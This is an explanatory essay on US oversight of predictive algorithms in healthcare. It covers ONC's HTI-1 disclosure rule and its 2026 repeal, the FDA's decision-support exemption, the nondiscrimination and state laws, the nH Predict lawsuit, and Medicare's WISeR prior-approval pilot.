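The duty came from a regulation called HTI-1, published in January 2024 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. ONC sets the standards for certifying health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey cited by ONC, 96% of hospitals had it, so rules for certified software could reach nearly all of them.

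HTI-1 covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. It applied regardless of the level of risk, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). The rule covered simple regression models and probably also language models that supported medical decisions (Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*).

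ONC first proposed to cover every predictive tool that the health record software "enables or interfaces with". After objections, it limited the rule to tools supplied by the record vendor, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The rule therefore covered Epic's sepsis model but not models that hospitals built themselves. Software like the care-management score, which predicted cost instead of need, would not have been covered if the hospital had bought it from another company.

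ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024) linked the rule to President Biden's executive orders on racial equity and on AI. The rule also followed studies that found faults in the care-management score and the sepsis model, and it called for much of the disclosure that Diakopoulos and the AI Now Institute had wanted. The critics probably supplied many of the ideas, and the change of government in 2021 made a rule possible.

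### What a hospital could learn about a sepsis alert

HTI-1 called the required facts "source attributes". There are 31 for a predictive tool, in nine groups, in the regulation text that ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) reproduces. For a sepsis alert, they would cover the following:

| Group | Attributes | What the hospital could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built the alert, who paid for it, and what its score means |
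| Purpose | 4 | Which patients and staff it is for, and whether it informs a decision or replaces one |
| Cautions | 2 | Where not to use it, such as on a children's ward, and its known limits |
| Development data | 4 | Whose records trained it, whether it uses facts such as race or age, and how relevant the records are to the intended setting |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
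| External validation | 4 | Who tested it elsewhere, where, how and on which patients |
| Performance | 5 | Its accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data, and any studies of its effect on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone rechecks its accuracy and fairness, and any local results |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates it and corrects faults |

The rule required developers to disclose tests but not to carry them out. If nobody had tested the alert outside the developer's own data, or studied its effect on patients, the developer could mark that information as unavailable. Such a disclosure would still have been useful before hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, because they could have asked why there was no outside test.

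The attributes might not have exposed that model's other weakness, its use of antibiotic orders, because developers did not have to list every input. They did have to disclose whether a tool used certain personal facts, such as race, sex, age and social circumstances.

HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, considering validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. A developer could keep a model that nobody could interpret, as long as it had considered the problem. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, developers also had to describe how they acquired, managed and used data, and publish a summary of their risk management. Many commenters feared the rule would expose their trade secrets, but ONC saw no new risk to proprietary information. Developers assessed their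 own tools, so their assessments were weaker evidence than an independent audit.

### Why ONC repealed the disclosures

ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025, when the duty had been in force for less than a year. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. The final rule of 26 October 2026 removes only 14 and also revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC dropped 20 of its planned removals but still repealed the source attributes and the risk-management duty in full.

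ONC's reasons for the repeal appear in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the decision. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The cost argument is hard to assess because the $1.55 billion that the health department expects HTI-5 to save covers the whole rule, not just the disclosures. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, breaks the figure down as $108.1 million a year, continuing indefinitely and discounted at 7%. Vendors had also already paid to build the disclosures, and the rule cannot recover that money. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the final rule and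 noted that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

Politics explains the timing better than evidence about the disclosures does. When ONC proposed the repeal, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Eleven or twelve months was too short to find out whether the disclosures changed what hospitals bought, especially as many contracts would not have come up for renewal. ONC also describes the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), as carrying out President Trump's executive orders on deregulation and competition.

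### Who the readers were

Most of the public comments on the disclosures opposed the repeal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study how a developer validated a sepsis alert, but the staff who choose, buy and monitor software do, and their decision affects every patient the tool scores.

ONC had some grounds for judging the rule by what clinicians did, since its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged them to tell their managers and software vendors to "show me the source attributes!" But the rule let vendors put this information behind a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), so low use by clinicians may partly reflect where vendors put it.

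Two documents also suggest that others meant to use the disclosures. In *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, expected organisations to use them to evaluate tools. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide to governing medical AI, requires them in its checklist for accepting a new tool. Neither document shows how many hospitals used the disclosures this way.

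No one seems to have published figures that would settle the dispute, and a simple count of views could mislead. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 clinicians and ten predictive tools. In a year, clinicians open the tools' disclosures 30 times, and the committee that approves software opens each tool's disclosures once. That is only 40 views, but if the committee rejects a sepsis alert after seeing that it has no outside validation, its decision changes the care of thousands of patients. Researchers would need to know which staff opened the disclosures and whether committee minutes or contracts mention them.

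Low use by clinicians would at most justify dropping the requirement to provide the attributes in doctors' software. ONC could still have kept a requirement to send buyers the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their contracts instead. A large hospital group may well get them that way, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to check the information it receives.

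### The FDA's test: can a clinician review the basis?

ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety depends on which software the FDA reviews. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with patient information or general medical information, and must support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

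The last condition makes the exemption depend on whether a doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation. For example, a hypothetical program that recommends an antibiotic could qualify if it lists the patient's laboratory result, a penicillin allergy and the relevant treatment guideline, but not if it gives no reasons. A neural network with an after-the-fact explanation is harder to classify, because the doctor may be reviewing reasons that the network did not use.

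Congress passed the Act in December 2016, before the AI Now Institute's recommendation and Knight's article, so neither could have prompted it. The test may still encourage developers to make their software easier to review, since this can spare them the expense of FDA authorisation.

In guidance published in September 2022, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. It recommended that developers explain a tool's inputs, logic, data and validation in plain language. It excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a doctor would not have time to review the reasons for its recommendation, and listed sepsis alerts as an example of a medical device. The guidance was not binding, and hospitals went on using Epic's model without FDA authorisation. The FDA did authorise an AI sepsis test from another company, Prenosis, in April 2024.

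The FDA loosened the guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options did not qualify for the exemption. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, including letting the doctor review the basis for the recommendation.

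This change weakens ONC's case for the repeal. Software that passes the FDA's test gets no FDA review, so a hospital needs another source of information on how well it works. HTI-1 provided one for tools supplied by record vendors, but ONC withdrew it nine months after the FDA widened the group of tools it would not review. In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*), but a discussion paper imposes no duties.

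### Discrimination law, accreditation and the states

The other safeguard ONC named is the nondiscrimination rule, which applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

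A hospital often has to ask the vendor which inputs a tool uses. HTI-1 required record vendors to disclose most of these inputs, and ONC said in a 2024 leaflet for clinicians that the information would help with the nondiscrimination rule. ONC cites that rule as a reason for repealing the disclosure requirement, but the repeal has made it harder for hospitals to comply with the rule.

Checking inputs can also miss bias. The care-management score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to look into it, but its inputs did not reveal the bias against Black patients. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the bias.

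Accreditation could eventually fill part of the gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals set up a body to oversee AI, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them after adoption and report safety problems confidentially. Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing accreditation. If the Joint Commission made following it a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to demand test results from vendors.

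State laws mostly require healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI. Since January 2025, California clinics have had to disclose when generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, unless a qualified professional has reviewed it. Since September 2025, Texas practitioners have had to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. Patients can ask questions after receiving these notices, but the notices do not show how accurate the tool is or who tested it.

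### nH Predict and California's limits on insurers

Insurers use predictive software to help decide what care they will pay for. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in Minnesota over a tool called nH Predict. It estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, by comparing them with earlier patients. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying for care too early, and that staff refused requests to see the tool's reports, saying they were proprietary. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions.

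The complaint alleges a 90% error rate because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. It estimates that about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, and no one would know whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%.

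High reversal rates are also common among insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. KFF, a health research group, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023 and won 81.7% of those appeals at least in part. This suggests that insurers refuse a good deal of care they should approve, but it does not show that software is to blame.

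In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith survived. UnitedHealth had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the case depends largely on who made those decisions, and the plaintiffs can win without proving that the algorithm was inaccurate. In February 2024 Medicare had told insurers that an algorithm could assist a decision, but that they must consider each patient's circumstances.

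California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Software used in these decisions must take account of the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on data about groups. Insurers must let state regulators inspect it. The law does not cover Medicare Advantage, so it would not have protected the patients in the nH Predict case. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits on automated refusals in 2025.

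A doctor's signature may add little protection. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its review process. California regulators could use their right of inspection to collect review times and find out whether doctors there were making decisions or approving the software's. No such inspection seems to have been published.

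### WISeR: 62% approved before human review, 84% after

WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, provides rare figures on the software and its human reviewers. Traditional Medicare seldom requires advance approval for treatment, but in six states the pilot has companies use AI to review requests for certain services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies earn part of their pay from the savings on requests they refuse. A human clinician must make any decision to refuse.

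EFF sued for the pilot's records and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic, which summarises them, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% had approval after human review. If reviewers left the AI's approvals alone, the results for every 1,000 requests were:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 620 | 380 |
| After human review | 840 | 160 |

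Reviewers therefore approved 220 of the 380 requests that the AI had not approved, or 58%. Nonalgorithmic describes this as reversing the machine, but 58% is not an error rate. The AI is not allowed to refuse a request by itself, so a well-designed system would approve the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a clinician, who would approve many of them. Human review still mattered, because 220 more requests in every 1,000 would have failed if the AI's answer had been final.

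The figures don't show how many of the 620 automatic approvals were wrong, how many of the 160 refusals were justified, or how long patients waited for a reviewer. Medicare could check the decisions by giving a random sample of requests to independent doctors who don't know the original outcome. This check is more important because the companies have a financial interest in refusing requests.

The records also show that in the first three months Medicare sent four of the six companies compliance demands over late decisions, apparently inaccurate refusals and an online portal that was not ready at launch. Medicare did not announce the demands, so patients and doctors learned of the problems only because EFF went to court.

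HTI-1 reached "rule made" and at least partly "rule obeyed", because vendors had to build the disclosures to keep their software certified. No hospital is publicly known to have refused or dropped a tool because of these disclosures, and the duty to provide them will have lasted just under two years. The nondiscrimination rule and the state laws on insurers have also reached "rule made", but little evidence about compliance has been published so far. WISeR runs counter to the AI Now Institute's demand, because it brought AI into a part of a public programme that had mostly not used it.
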